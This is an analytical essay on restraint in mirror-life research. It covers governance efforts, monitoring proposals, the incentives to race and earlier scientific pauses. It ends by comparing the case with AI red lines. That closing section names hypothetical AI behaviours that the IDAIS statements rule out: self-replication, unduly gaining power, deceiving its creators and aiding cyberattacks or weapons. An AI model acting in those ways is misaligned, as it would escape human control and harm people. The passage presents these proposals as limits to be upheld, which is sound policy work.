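*Mirror life* (UK Government Office for Science, 2025) contains notes from a roundtable of British experts that the government's chief scientific adviser chaired in January of that year. The participants wanted funders, researchers, governments and civil society to write guidelines that would prevent anyone from developing replicating mirror organisms. They also proposed an international agreement to monitor research into self-replicating mirror cells and decide on safeguards case by case. This second proposal is in tension with the first, because it seems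 to assume that some of this research will go ahead. The office added that the notes are not government policy.

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes the 2024 recommendation against creating mirror organisms but adds none of its own. It refers governments to WHO's existing guidance on responsible use of the life sciences, which offers tools for reviewing research, overseeing funding and deciding what to publish. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board went further in its brief *Mirror Life*, which BBC Science Focus dates to a month later. According to United Nations University's summary, the brief calls for multilateral action, perhaps through a dedicated global forum, to define "red lines" and strengthen monitoring well before mirror life becomes feasible.

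| Date | Who | What they did | Kind of act | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, published June 2025 | UK Government Office for Science roundtable | Advised guidelines to prevent replicating mirror organisms, and international monitoring | Expert advice | Nobody |
| 2025 | 96 signatories at Spirit of Asilomar | Opposed creating mirror life without convincing evidence of safety | Recommendation | Nobody |
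| 2025 | Paris conference on mirror life | Reported broad agreement that nobody should create it | Conference report | Nobody |
| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Recommendation | Nobody |
| September 2025 | Germany's ZKBS | Warned of serious risks and asked for a wide debate | Expert advice | Nobody |
| October 2025 | UKRI | Added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse | Funder guidance | No ban on any project |
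| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy | Ruled out paying for research towards mirror organisms | Refusal to fund | Its own spending |
| Undated | Sloan Foundation | Ruled out the same goal | Refusal to fund | Its own spending |
| February 2026 | WHO | Explained the risks and pointed to existing guidance | Information | Nobody |
| February 2026 | NTI and CACDA | Said mirror organisms should never exist and asked for frameworks | Recommendation | Nobody |
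| March 2026 | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Asked for red lines, monitoring and a global forum | Advice to the Secretary-General | Nobody |

The 11 entries in the table are also not 11 separate assessments of the biology, because scientists who wrote the 2024 statement took part in some of them. Greg Winter and Yizhi Cai, two of the statement's 38 authors, were among the 12 people at the British roundtable. Another author, Matthew Nicotra, helped to write RAND's 2026 strategy. Two more, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, are among the four co-chairs of the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund provides its secretariat. People who believe in a danger naturally keep working on it, and these scientists may be the reason that so many institutions have taken an interest.

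Participants in the British roundtable thought that chemists could not yet make some promising mirror medicines at scale, and they called large-scale production a key motivation for developing mirror organisms. WHO thinks improved chemistry could meet the medical need, and sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. If the British group is right, keeping these commitments could mean giving up more medical benefit than WHO suggests, at least until the chemistry improves.

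### What the law covers

No entry in the table is a law. In February 2026 The Biologist reported "no sign of a moratorium" on research aimed directly at mirror life. As of June, Carnegie's working group had not yet published its planned recommendations to governments and international bodies on where to put guardrails. In July, Kalra and colleagues were still asking for legislation and treaties. These sources describe proposals for binding rules, but none surveys every country's laws.

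The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention may already cover part of the problem. It bars member states from developing biological agents that have no peaceful justification, so a member government that built a mirror bacterium as a weapon would be breaking it. But a laboratory that built one out of curiosity, or to manufacture drugs, could say that its purpose was peaceful. Policy researchers at RAND and elsewhere have discussed banning mirror cells through the convention, which could make the purpose irrelevant.

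The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Adding mirror cells to the treaty would make the prohibition clearer and give governments firmer grounds for complaint, but would not help anyone find a hidden laboratory.

Many people in the field doubt that they need new law yet. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told The Biologist that scientists and officials tend to favour self-regulation, and that many initially think it may be enough. After her colleagues took them through scenarios, such as one in which political tension between countries drives the development of a new biological weapon, many of the experts said that current instruments were inadequate. RAND chose the scenarios, so the shift is not very surprising. But the exercise does show that self-regulation is limited, because it works only on people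 who accept that the danger is real.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions about policy questions, asks whether government agencies in the United States, the European Union or Britain will classify mirror biology under their dual-use rules by the end of 2030. Dual-use research is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. Classification would be a modest step, since it usually means extra review rather than a ban. Forecasters can still treat it as an open question, which suggests that governments are far from a treaty.

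### RAND's case for acting first

Kalra and colleagues propose a plan for turning advice into commitments. They treat the possibility that the experts' warning is right as reason enough to plan, without claiming to have settled the biology. Anyone who rejects the warning will therefore have little use for the plan.

RAND's researchers argue on their project page, *Mirror Life*, that governments cannot regulate mirror life the way they often regulate technology, by letting it develop, watching for harm and adjusting the rules as they learn. Once a viable mirror organism existed, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. Kalra and colleagues add that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment and defence become impossible. They see few reliable warning signs before that moment, so a government waiting for one might get none.

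This is the most debatable part of the strategy. Zhu would use the first synthetic cell of ordinary handedness as a signal to write rules, and the mirror ribosome is another candidate. Zakaria herself wants people to agree on which signs to look for and who should look for them. RAND's position is easier to defend as a point about timing. Even if a synthetic cell gave fair warning, governments would need years to negotiate a treaty, and nobody knows whether they would have that long. The British roundtable asked that preparations stay in proportion to the long timescale and the low likelihood of success. Drafting laws and holding talks would fit that advice, because both would cost little compared with a large programme of vaccines or stockpiles.

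The second part of the strategy is to involve China from the start. An agreement among American allies alone would leave out one of the countries most able to do the work, and Chinese officials might see it as an attempt to keep a technology for the West. They might then support a programme as a precaution, which would seem to confirm American fears. Kalra and colleagues warn that approaches confined to one bloc could provoke the competition they are meant to prevent. They want American and Chinese scientists to assess the risk together and agree on norms early.

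Chinese scientists signed the 2024 statement, CACDA joined NTI in rejecting mirror organisms outright, and Liu, who heads a large Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, co-chairs Carnegie's group in a personal capacity. These unofficial steps may make a government agreement easier to reach, but a ministry under pressure could disown any of them.

RAND also prefers openness to secrecy, partly for practical reasons. The materials are available around the world and many countries have the scientific skills, so no single government could keep the subject to itself. Secrecy would also make innocent work look suspicious. If the United States studied defences against mirror bacteria in a classified laboratory, a foreign intelligence service that learned of the laboratory but not its purpose would have to consider the worst explanation. If the same scientists worked in public with foreign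 colleagues, outsiders could see what they were doing.

Openness includes informing the public. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments should lead this effort and be transparent about the risk. They also recommend choosing analogies carefully and preparing for objections. This advice is sensible because journalists have already confused mirror molecules with mirror organisms. Governments would have to be equally frank about the uncertainty, or critics like Ellington will reasonably accuse them of exaggerating.

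The most unusual recommendation is for the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Arms-control promises often depend on what the other side does, because a country that disarms alone may be vulnerable to one that does not. Kalra and colleagues think this reasoning fails for mirror life because a mirror organism made by anyone, including the United States, could endanger the whole world.

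If American officials suspected a foreign laboratory of building a mirror bacterium, starting their own programme would not make anyone safer. If they were wrong, they would create a danger that did not exist. If they were right, a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first, and it would add another place from which one could escape. Threatening to release it in retaliation would hardly be credible, since it could kill Americans as well. A promise not to build mirror bacteria that held only until suspicion arose would therefore fail when it was most needed.

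Researchers can already test mirror-image drugs on ordinary bacteria by relying on symmetry. An American defence planner might still reasonably argue that scientists would want actual mirror-image bacteria to test drugs and vaccines against, but medicines could not protect wild animals and plants anyway. RAND treats countermeasures as a limited fallback.

An unconditional promise could still be weak. The United States gives up little by renouncing something nobody there is known to be building, and a later president could change the policy. Foreign governments would have more reason to believe the promise if Congress put it into law and American laboratories accepted some form of inspection. Kalra and colleagues recommend legislation, monitoring and verification.

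### Whether anyone is still trying

The table contains almost no prohibitions, so there is very little to comply with. The practical test is whether anyone is still working towards a mirror organism, and published accounts seem to disagree about this.

The Biologist reported in February 2026 that the scientists who wrote the 2024 statement did not believe any researchers were actively pursuing mirror bacteria. The same month, WHO said that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria". In July, Kalra and colleagues made a weaker claim than WHO's, writing that "some laboratories have articulated the goal of constructing a viable mirror cell".

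The first claim rests on what the co-authors know. They are well placed to know, because several of them used to have this goal and are likely to hear of rivals through conferences, grant panels and former students. But the claim is still the belief of one network, and it appears in several publications because the same scientists keep making it. None of the accounts describes an audit of laboratories or a search of grant records. The co-authors also have some interest in reporting success, though they would have an equally strong reason to warn others if they found someone still pursuing the goal.

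RAND's summary of its strategy does not name the laboratories or give dates. A laboratory that "has articulated" a goal may since have dropped it, as Michael Kay's and the recipients of the 2019 grant did. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post about the 2024 statement, also called mirror life "a long-term goal of multiple research labs". That reasonably described the field before the statement, but it is not evidence of what laboratories intend in 2026. If RAND knows of newer cases, naming them would show whether any laboratories still have this goal.

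WHO does not identify anyone either. Its next sentence is about mirror genomes, sets of mirror proteins and other enabling technologies, so WHO may be counting research on components as early work towards the organism, whatever the researchers intend. By that standard the work continues, because Zhu's group is working towards a mirror ribosome.

The three claims are therefore probably compatible. Some laboratories once stated the goal, nobody in the co-authors' network knows of one that still pursues it, and several continue to make parts that could help build a mirror bacterium. Probably no open research programme aims to make one, though there is much less evidence about secret programmes.

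Silence may also be becoming weaker evidence that no one is trying to make mirror bacteria. It was fairly good evidence before 2024, when a team with this goal had every reason to announce it, and UC San Diego celebrated the 2019 grant in a press release. A team with the same goal today would expect criticism and a refusal from some funders, so it would be wise to say nothing or to describe the work differently.

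Somebody would probably notice a crash programme to build a mirror cell in a country with open budgets and a free press. The technical report uses the Human Genome Project as its yardstick for the effort needed to finish within a decade. That project cost around $290 million a year on the Congressional Research Service's figures, nearly 300 times the roughly $1 million a year of the 2019 mirror-cell grant. A programme of that size would also need hundreds of specialists and a great deal of unusual chemistry. A determined state could hide it better, as the Soviet example shows, and a slower effort could spread its spending over decades and look much like ordinary research.

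A programme to make mirror bacteria would still have to be enormous, which makes it easier to spot. Detection will get harder as the techniques get cheaper, which is another reason to set up a monitoring system early.

### What monitoring could and could not see

A monitoring system could look for plans, components or the organism itself. Plans are the easiest to find when people are honest, because funders can read proposals and share what they learn, and anybody can read published papers. But a scientist who conceals her purpose will evade both checks.

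Purchases of components are harder to disguise, which is why the 2024 statement suggested tracking orders for the raw materials of mirror DNA. NTI and CACDA asked governments to require screening of DNA and RNA orders and the customers who place them, but did not connect this with mirror life. Such screening usually checks an order against the genes of known dangerous organisms, so governments would have to extend it to check handedness too.

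The British roundtable suggested a limit on the length of mirror DNA, which a supplier could measure. A long enough strand could hold the genes of a whole organism, while the short strands that drug developers use would stay below the limit. The participants acknowledged that a limit would affect people who want to store data in long mirror DNA. It also would not stop a laboratory that could make its own.

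According to the UK Government Office for Science, current surveillance could not detect mirror life itself, because existing methods recognise only molecules of natural handedness. Many tests, for example, identify a microbe by copying its DNA with a natural enzyme, which cannot copy mirror DNA. Other tests use antibodies, which would have to fit mirror-image molecules. A doctor might see bacteria in a patient's blood under a microscope and still get negative results from every standard test. That mismatch could be a clue, but only to a doctor who had some reason to think of mirror life.

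In *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (October 2026), the British chemists MacKenzie, Black and Pal proposed a direct way to check handedness. They would add fluorescent dyes that attach to parts of a cell, such as its membranes or DNA. Under suitable conditions, the dye emits light whose waves twist like a corkscrew, in a direction that depends on the handedness of the molecules involved. If the dye itself has no handedness, a mirror cell should produce the opposite twist from its ordinary counterpart.

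Researchers can develop the method without a mirror organism, which is part of its appeal. They can measure the light from an ordinary cell and reverse the result to predict what a mirror cell would give. If the dye is chiral, they would first put its mirror image into the ordinary cell. Nield, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that the chemists ran no tests for the paper and that the next step is to try some of the dyes on ordinary cells. Known physics supports the principle, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a real sample.

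False alarms are one difficulty, because mirror bacteria would be extremely rare and might not exist at all. To use invented numbers, if one dye gave a wrong reading on one sample in a thousand, an agency that screened a million samples would get about a thousand false alarms. If a second dye was wrong equally often, and the two errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about one sample in the million. This is why MacKenzie and colleagues want to use a panel of many dyes. But the errors might not be independent. Ordinary bacteria have some right-handed amino acids in their walls, for instance, and an unusual species might cause false readings with several dyes at once.

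A few mirror cells would also be hard to detect early in an outbreak, because a sample of soil or blood would contain far more ordinary material, whose light could drown out their signal. A microscope that examined cells one at a time might avoid this problem, and the chemists discuss adapting microscopes to do this, but someone would still have to choose the right sample.

The test could be more useful to an inspector visiting a laboratory, who would have a culture to test instead of a river to search. The inspector would need access to the laboratory, which no agreement yet provides. She would also be looking for a finished organism, and Kalra and colleagues say a preventive system must never let anyone reach that stage.

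## The incentive to be first, and why it has not yet broken the restraint

The laboratory that built the first mirror bacterium could claim one of the great firsts in biology. Ting Zhu told Peplow that mirror-image systems would be "an entirely new tree" of life rather than another branch. Researchers who decide not to pursue this achievement leave it open to anyone who disagrees with them, or who agrees but wants it more than they do.

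### Why science punishes waiting

The sociologist Robert Merton explained in 1957 why scientists care about coming first. They publish their results for anyone to use for free, so a discoverer has nothing to sell. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes Merton as writing that property rights in science become "whittled down to just this one", the recognition that a particular scientist produced the result. This credit, which scientists call priority, helps them win jobs, grants and prizes, and anyone who waits may lose it.

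Charles Darwin nearly lost the credit for natural selection because he was cautious about publishing it. He worked out the theory in the late 1830s and still had not published it in 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing the same idea. Darwin's friends arranged a joint presentation within weeks, and he published *On the Origin of Species* the next year.

Hill and Stein measured how much scientists lose by publishing second. They studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and must deposit their results in a shared database before a journal will publish them. The database hides each deposit for a few months, so two teams can finish work on the same protein without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning ones, which still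 left them with 44 per cent of the total for both papers.

Scientists expect the penalty for coming second to be much worse than it is. The 822 who answered Hill and Stein's survey thought a paper beaten to publication would get 59 per cent fewer citations. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, compared with an estimate of 3 per cent from the database. Because people choose projects according to what they expect, the fear of coming second probably influences them more than the actual penalty justifies.

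Holding back from building a mirror cell could hurt a scientist's career more than these figures suggest, because the losing teams in those races had still finished their work, while a laboratory that never builds the cell has no paper on it to publish. Novices who lost a race also got 34 per cent fewer citations for their later work, compared with 16 per cent fewer for veterans. A researcher starting out in 2035 will have less to fall back on than Jack Szostak, who already had a Nobel Prize when he asked for a halt, or George Church and Craig Venter, who were already famous.

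### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories could each build a mirror bacterium, and each must decide whether to do so without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table are invented and represent how much each laboratory values each outcome, counting credit, money and safety.

| | Laboratory B refrains | Laboratory B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
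| **Laboratory A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by refraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A private promise between the laboratories would not solve it, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

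If funders and peers withhold credit from anyone who races, and this lowers the value of racing by 2, then racing alone is worth 2 and racing against a rival is worth −1. A now does better to refrain whether B refrains (3 against 2) or races (0 against −1), so neither laboratory has to trust the other. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because racing was only ever ahead by 1.

This kind of penalty suits the motive to be first because a scientist has to announce a result to get credit for it, and her peers can then refuse her that credit. But the penalty deters her only if she believes they will refuse. If she thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that they would do so for a spectacular result, the expected penalty would fall from 2 to 0.8, and racing would be worthwhile again. Refusals by funders are more dependable because they take effect before there is a result to impress anyone.

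The belief that a penalty exists can be enough to deter people. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on technologies that people chose not to develop, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

The game also assumes that both laboratories would want to make a mirror bacterium if they could do so without penalty. A laboratory that accepted the 2024 warning would assign racing a payoff far below zero and would need no penalty to deter it. Kalra and colleagues expect the danger to come from people who reject the warning, who think they can control the risk, or who want a weapon and assume they could control it. Withholding credit might deter ambitious scientists in the first two groups. It would not deter a weapons programme, which does not seek credit, and would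 do very little to deter someone who sincerely believes that a mirror bacterium would benefit the world.

### When one optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this last problem by imagining several groups that could each take a step affecting everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, and each independently estimates the step's net benefit. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If any group can act alone, the decision depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. A group can therefore take a harmful step even when no group is selfish and the average group judges the step correctly.

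If each of N groups independently has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If five groups could build a mirror bacterium and each had a 5 per cent chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 23 per cent. With 50 groups, it rises to about 92 per cent.

To bring the risk from 50 groups back down to 23 per cent, each group's chance of going ahead would have to fall from 5 per cent to about half of one per cent. A warning strong enough for a small field may therefore be too weak for a large one, and the field may grow. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers as concluding that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might try.

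The assumption of independence probably makes these figures too high. Researchers who have read the same technical report and talked to the same immunologists will tend to reach the same verdict. If they always agreed, 50 groups would be no more likely than one to go ahead. Publishing the evidence therefore helped both by making each group less likely to build the organism and by making their judgements less independent. Sharing evidence is the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues recommend, though they warn that people often still disagree after hearing all of it.

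Some experts still disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He expects mirror organisms to be far less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. Nothing suggests that Perrin wants to build a mirror organism, but somebody who does could reach the same view.

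Bostrom and colleagues recommend that a group that finds itself the only one willing to act ask why all the others decided against it, and consider that its own estimate of the action's value may be the most mistaken. In one of their examples, a group deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but when four groups could each act, each should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

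Few people reason so carefully about their own errors, so an easier rule may be more useful. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas sum up one such rule as "comply in action, defy in thought" in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper. A dissenter may say that the majority is wrong but should not act alone. Scientific institutions can support the rule. In the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for possible misuse after two studies that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons. The public critics of the 2024 statement seem to be following the rule already, since Andrew Ellington, Perrin and Zhu have argued their case in the press and in journals.

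*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view of people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives their principle little support. Science owes a great deal to people who ignored the consensus, including Kevin Esvelt, who investigated mirror bacteria while most of the field thought the idea was cool. But most scientific mistakes are recoverable, so a society that tolerates many of them can still benefit overall. A rule of deference makes more sense for the few acts that nobody could undo.

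Restraint can also fail because a well-meaning person fears what others are doing. Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. A biologist who suspected a foreign mirror-life programme might reason the same way.

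### Why nobody seems to be racing

There are several possible explanations for the apparent lack of competitors, and the record supports some better than others.

The simplest explanation is that nobody can yet build a mirror cell. Estimates still put it 10 to 30 years away. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the statement, told BBC Science Focus that scientists lack both "the ingredients and the recipe", meaning the mirror parts and a method for assembling any cell from scratch. That distance makes restraint easier. But the cell was even further away in 2019, when American researchers accepted a grant to work towards it and announced the goal in a press release, so distance alone cannot explain why they later dropped it.

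The difficulty of making a mirror bacterium may not preserve the restraint for long, either. Maas lists features that seem to have helped people hold back from earlier technologies, including a long development path with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Mirror bacteria would take a long time to develop and the reward is uncertain, but mirror proteins and enzymes could be profitable well before anyone can make a bacterium. Chemists have other good reasons to work on these molecules, and their work will keep bringing a mirror bacterium closer.

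The small number of contenders, N in the terms of Bostrom and colleagues, has probably helped too. Very few laboratories ever said they wanted to make a mirror cell, so David Relman and his colleagues could talk to several of the main ones in person. The number may not stay small, because dozens of groups already make mirror molecules and many others are trying to build ordinary synthetic cells.

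Many of the contenders also signed the statement. Of the five scientists UC San Diego named when it announced the grant for the American project, four signed Adamala and colleagues' statement: Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs, Irene Chen and Kate Adamala. Each of them could see that their closest competitors had stopped. This explanation also fits the timing better than the distance of the goal does, because the same scientists had publicly pursued the goal before publicly giving it up.

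The 38 signatories include a Xinguang Zhu but not Ting Zhu, who leads one of the most advanced groups in the field. His absence would be the restraint's weakest point if it depended entirely on signatures. Ball (2023) reported in *Mirror-Image Life* that Ting Zhu aimed to assemble mirror components into synthetic cell-like entities that could replicate and metabolise, though he may have changed his plans since the 2024 statement. He has argued publicly that a mirror bacterium is much further off than people think, and he did not join the promise not to make one.

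The restraint seems to depend heavily on having other easy ways to get the benefits of mirror bacteria. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that this debate is easier than debates about other technologies because mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous" while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Researchers have stopped pursuing mirror bacteria but have kept working on the mirror ribosome, even though the same scientists gave the same warning to the same field. The ribosome would speed up drug discovery in a way that chemistry cannot yet fully match. This comparison is only a rough test of the explanation, because a ribosome is also much less dangerous than a bacterium.

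Money may explain some of this pattern. The American grant was modest, and nobody had to give up a profitable product, whereas AI companies might have to. Companies do have money at stake in mirror molecules, and people at these companies have been more wary of limits. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes Sven Klussmann of Aptarion Biotech, which develops mirror drugs, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early". David Van Valen, who founded another mirror-drug company, thinks most of the concerns are overblown. Oehm also co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, but he still wants a cautious limit. His company needs mirror molecules, not organisms, so the limit he recommends would cost it little.

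The scientists who gave up pursuing a mirror cell were rewarded with a widely discussed article in *Science* and attention for discovering that a goal of their own field might be disastrous. In the two-laboratory game, any reward above 1 for refraining would work as well as a penalty above 1 for racing. Organisations such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience now also offer grants to scientists who study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules or which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, according to BBC Science Focus.

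Nobody has measured how much this credit influenced the authors, and Adamala and John Glass both say evidence persuaded them. Such credit will be hard to earn again. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski gave much the same warning in 1992 and got little credit for it, and a student who quietly decides in 2035 not to build a mirror cell will not get an article in *Science* for that decision.

### Three earlier pauses

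All of these conditions arose together for mirror bacteria, so that case cannot show which matter most. Biologists had tried to restrain their own field at least three times before, under different conditions.

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers could already do the work, so any of them could have broken the pause immediately. The technique was spreading quickly, but few groups were competing yet, and several leading researchers had signed, including Berg, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen. The method had no good substitute, but the biotechnology industry did not yet exist and little money was at stake. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with safety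 rules. The signatories gave up very little credit, because the pause delayed everyone by about seven months and no one fell behind their competitors. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, partly for his work on recombinant DNA.

The 2012 pause on bird flu research also began after the work had become feasible. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had already made the airborne H5N1 viruses that the US biosecurity board reviewed. In January 2012 they and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, which they later extended to about a year. Only a few laboratories had the skills and secure facilities for the work, and the two main competitors had both signed the announcement. Critics thought safer methods could answer most of the same questions, but Fouchier and Kawaoka disagreed. Commercial interests were small, although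 the laboratories depended on public grants. Both men published their disputed results during the pause, so they kept the credit for being first. The signatories ended the pause in January 2013 without convincing their critics. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some of this research for three years.

Restraint on heritable genome editing failed. In March 2015, scientists writing in *Nature* and *Science* urged colleagues not to make genetic changes that children would inherit, and an international summit took a similar position that December. The gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such changes possible, and it was cheap enough that many laboratories working with a fertility clinic could have tried. Most of the scientists who could have tried had signed nothing, including He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from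 embryos he had edited. He wanted to protect them from HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had reliable ways to prevent fathers from passing it on. Chinese investigators later said that he had raised the money himself, so no funder could refuse him. He presented the work at an international summit and met condemnation instead of credit, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

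The comparison counts against some of the explanations. Restraint does not require the experiments to be far from feasible, because the first two pauses held when the experiments were already possible. A good substitute is not enough to ensure restraint, because He Jiankui's patients had one. Having little money at stake is not enough either, since He Jiankui was able to act alone partly because the work was cheap. The two pauses that held were short, and the people most able to break them had helped write them. The call that failed had no end date and covered many people who had never agreed to it.

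As in the two earlier pauses, few researchers are now in a position to be first, and many of them signed the call. But the restraint on mirror bacteria, like the one on genome editing, has no end date, and if the techniques become cheap, the researchers able to make mirror bacteria could become as numerous and as hard to reach as those in genome editing. Most researchers kept to the limit on genome editing, but if the warning about mirror bacteria is right, compliance by most researchers would not be enough.

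Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Biologists chose to pause in all three, so the cases are weak evidence about fields where nobody suggested pausing. They do suggest that signatures from the groups most likely to be first do more to maintain restraint than a larger number from everyone else, and that those signatures become less effective as new competitors enter the field.

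### Whether anything has tested the restraint

The absence of a mirror bacterium as of October 2026 is no evidence about the strength of the norm against making one, because nobody knows how to make one. Each of the three earlier pauses, by contrast, covered work that some people could have done immediately.

The payoffs in the two-laboratory game assume that a laboratory that races will succeed. If it had only a one-in-four chance of success and got nothing for failing, racing alone would be worth 1 on average, less than the 3 from shared restraint. A laboratory whose rival was holding back would then do better to hold back too, even without any penalty from funders or peers, and nobody could tell whether the threat of a penalty had made any difference.

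A penalty that seemed large enough while the goal was distant could fail just when somebody became able to reach it. Suppose the prize for racing alone grew from 4 to 6, perhaps because a mirror bacterium turned out to be useful for making drugs. With the penalty of 2, racing alone would be worth 4, more than the 3 from refraining, so each laboratory would want to go ahead as long as the other held back. The penalty would now have to exceed 3 to deter them.

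This objection is largely right, but it counts only finishing a mirror bacterium as defection. Nobody can do that, but researchers can start working towards one, as some did in 2019. They could state the goal, apply for money and recruit students. If the 2024 statement had changed nothing, some laboratories would probably have continued this work in public, but its co-authors know of none that has. This is modest evidence that the statement changed what people try to do, though some may only have stopped talking about it. A few of the co-authors also gave up work they cared about. Adamala wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the mirror-cell project had offered her "thrilling basic research".

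Maas warns against the opposite mistake. When people abandon a dangerous technology, later observers often assume that it would never have worked, because otherwise everyone would have raced for it. He thinks this leads them to underestimate how often restraint succeeds. By his count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He admits that some projects stopped because they looked too expensive or unlikely to work, but in other cases people held back because of risk, treaties or public pressure. If nobody has built a mirror bacterium by 2060, historians could similarly disagree about whether to credit the scientists who gave it up or conclude that it was always too hard.

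The restraint will face better tests before then. The first would be a working synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, which would supply much of the recipe that Oehm says is missing. Another would be a strong proposal for a mirror cell from a respected laboratory, when a funder had reason to think it might succeed. The restraint will also have to hold among a new generation of scientists, because most of the people who could build a mirror bacterium in the 2040s are students now and made no promise in 2024.

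The mirror ribosome is an early test of how far the restraint extends. The field never agreed to stop working on it, so researchers who continue are not breaking a promise. But Oehm told BBC Science Focus that some possible limits "are being eroded right now", before scientists have decided whether they want them. Researchers have mostly carried on where they can already make progress on something useful.

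That is a reason to seek firmer commitments soon. Nobody knows which laboratory or country would be first to make a mirror cell, so each gives up only a small chance of being first by agreeing not to try. Once one is clearly ahead, it will have much more to lose and more reason to object. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants to start with a global moratorium on research that explicitly aims at mirror cells. It would stop little work today, because so few people admit to doing any. But laboratories that had accepted it would find it harder to claim later that they had never agreed, and funders would have a clear reason to refuse them money for such work.

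## Whether the case is a model for AI capability red lines

AI researchers asked for early limits on their own field nine months before the biologists did. Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about the dangers of advanced AI. They published a list of red lines, which are abilities that AI systems should not have or thresholds at which development should stop. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Andrew Yao, one of China's top computer scientists, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners known for their research on neural networks.

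In 2026 the scientists who wrote the mirror-life statement knew of nobody still trying to make a mirror bacterium. That September, OpenAI released a model that it had rated at the most dangerous level for cyberattacks under its own safety policy. AI developers may be able to copy the biologists' method, or mirror bacteria may have been much easier to give up than AI capabilities.

### What the proposals ask for

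In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists wrote that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve it and help. They also wrote that no system should unduly increase its own power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* adds red lines against deceiving the system's creators and against conducting cyberattacks. The scientists put the burden on developers to show that a system would not cross these lines, much as the 2024 statement put the burden on anyone who wanted to build a mirror organism.

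The rule about copying concerns an ability, so the surest way to comply is not to build a system that has the ability. A company could build a system capable of seizing power and still comply with the rule about power if its safeguards worked, because that rule concerns behaviour. Adamala and colleagues refused to rely on safeguards for mirror bacteria because somebody could remove them. AI companies mostly do rely on safeguards, and many arguments about whether they have crossed a red line are about whether safeguards are enough.

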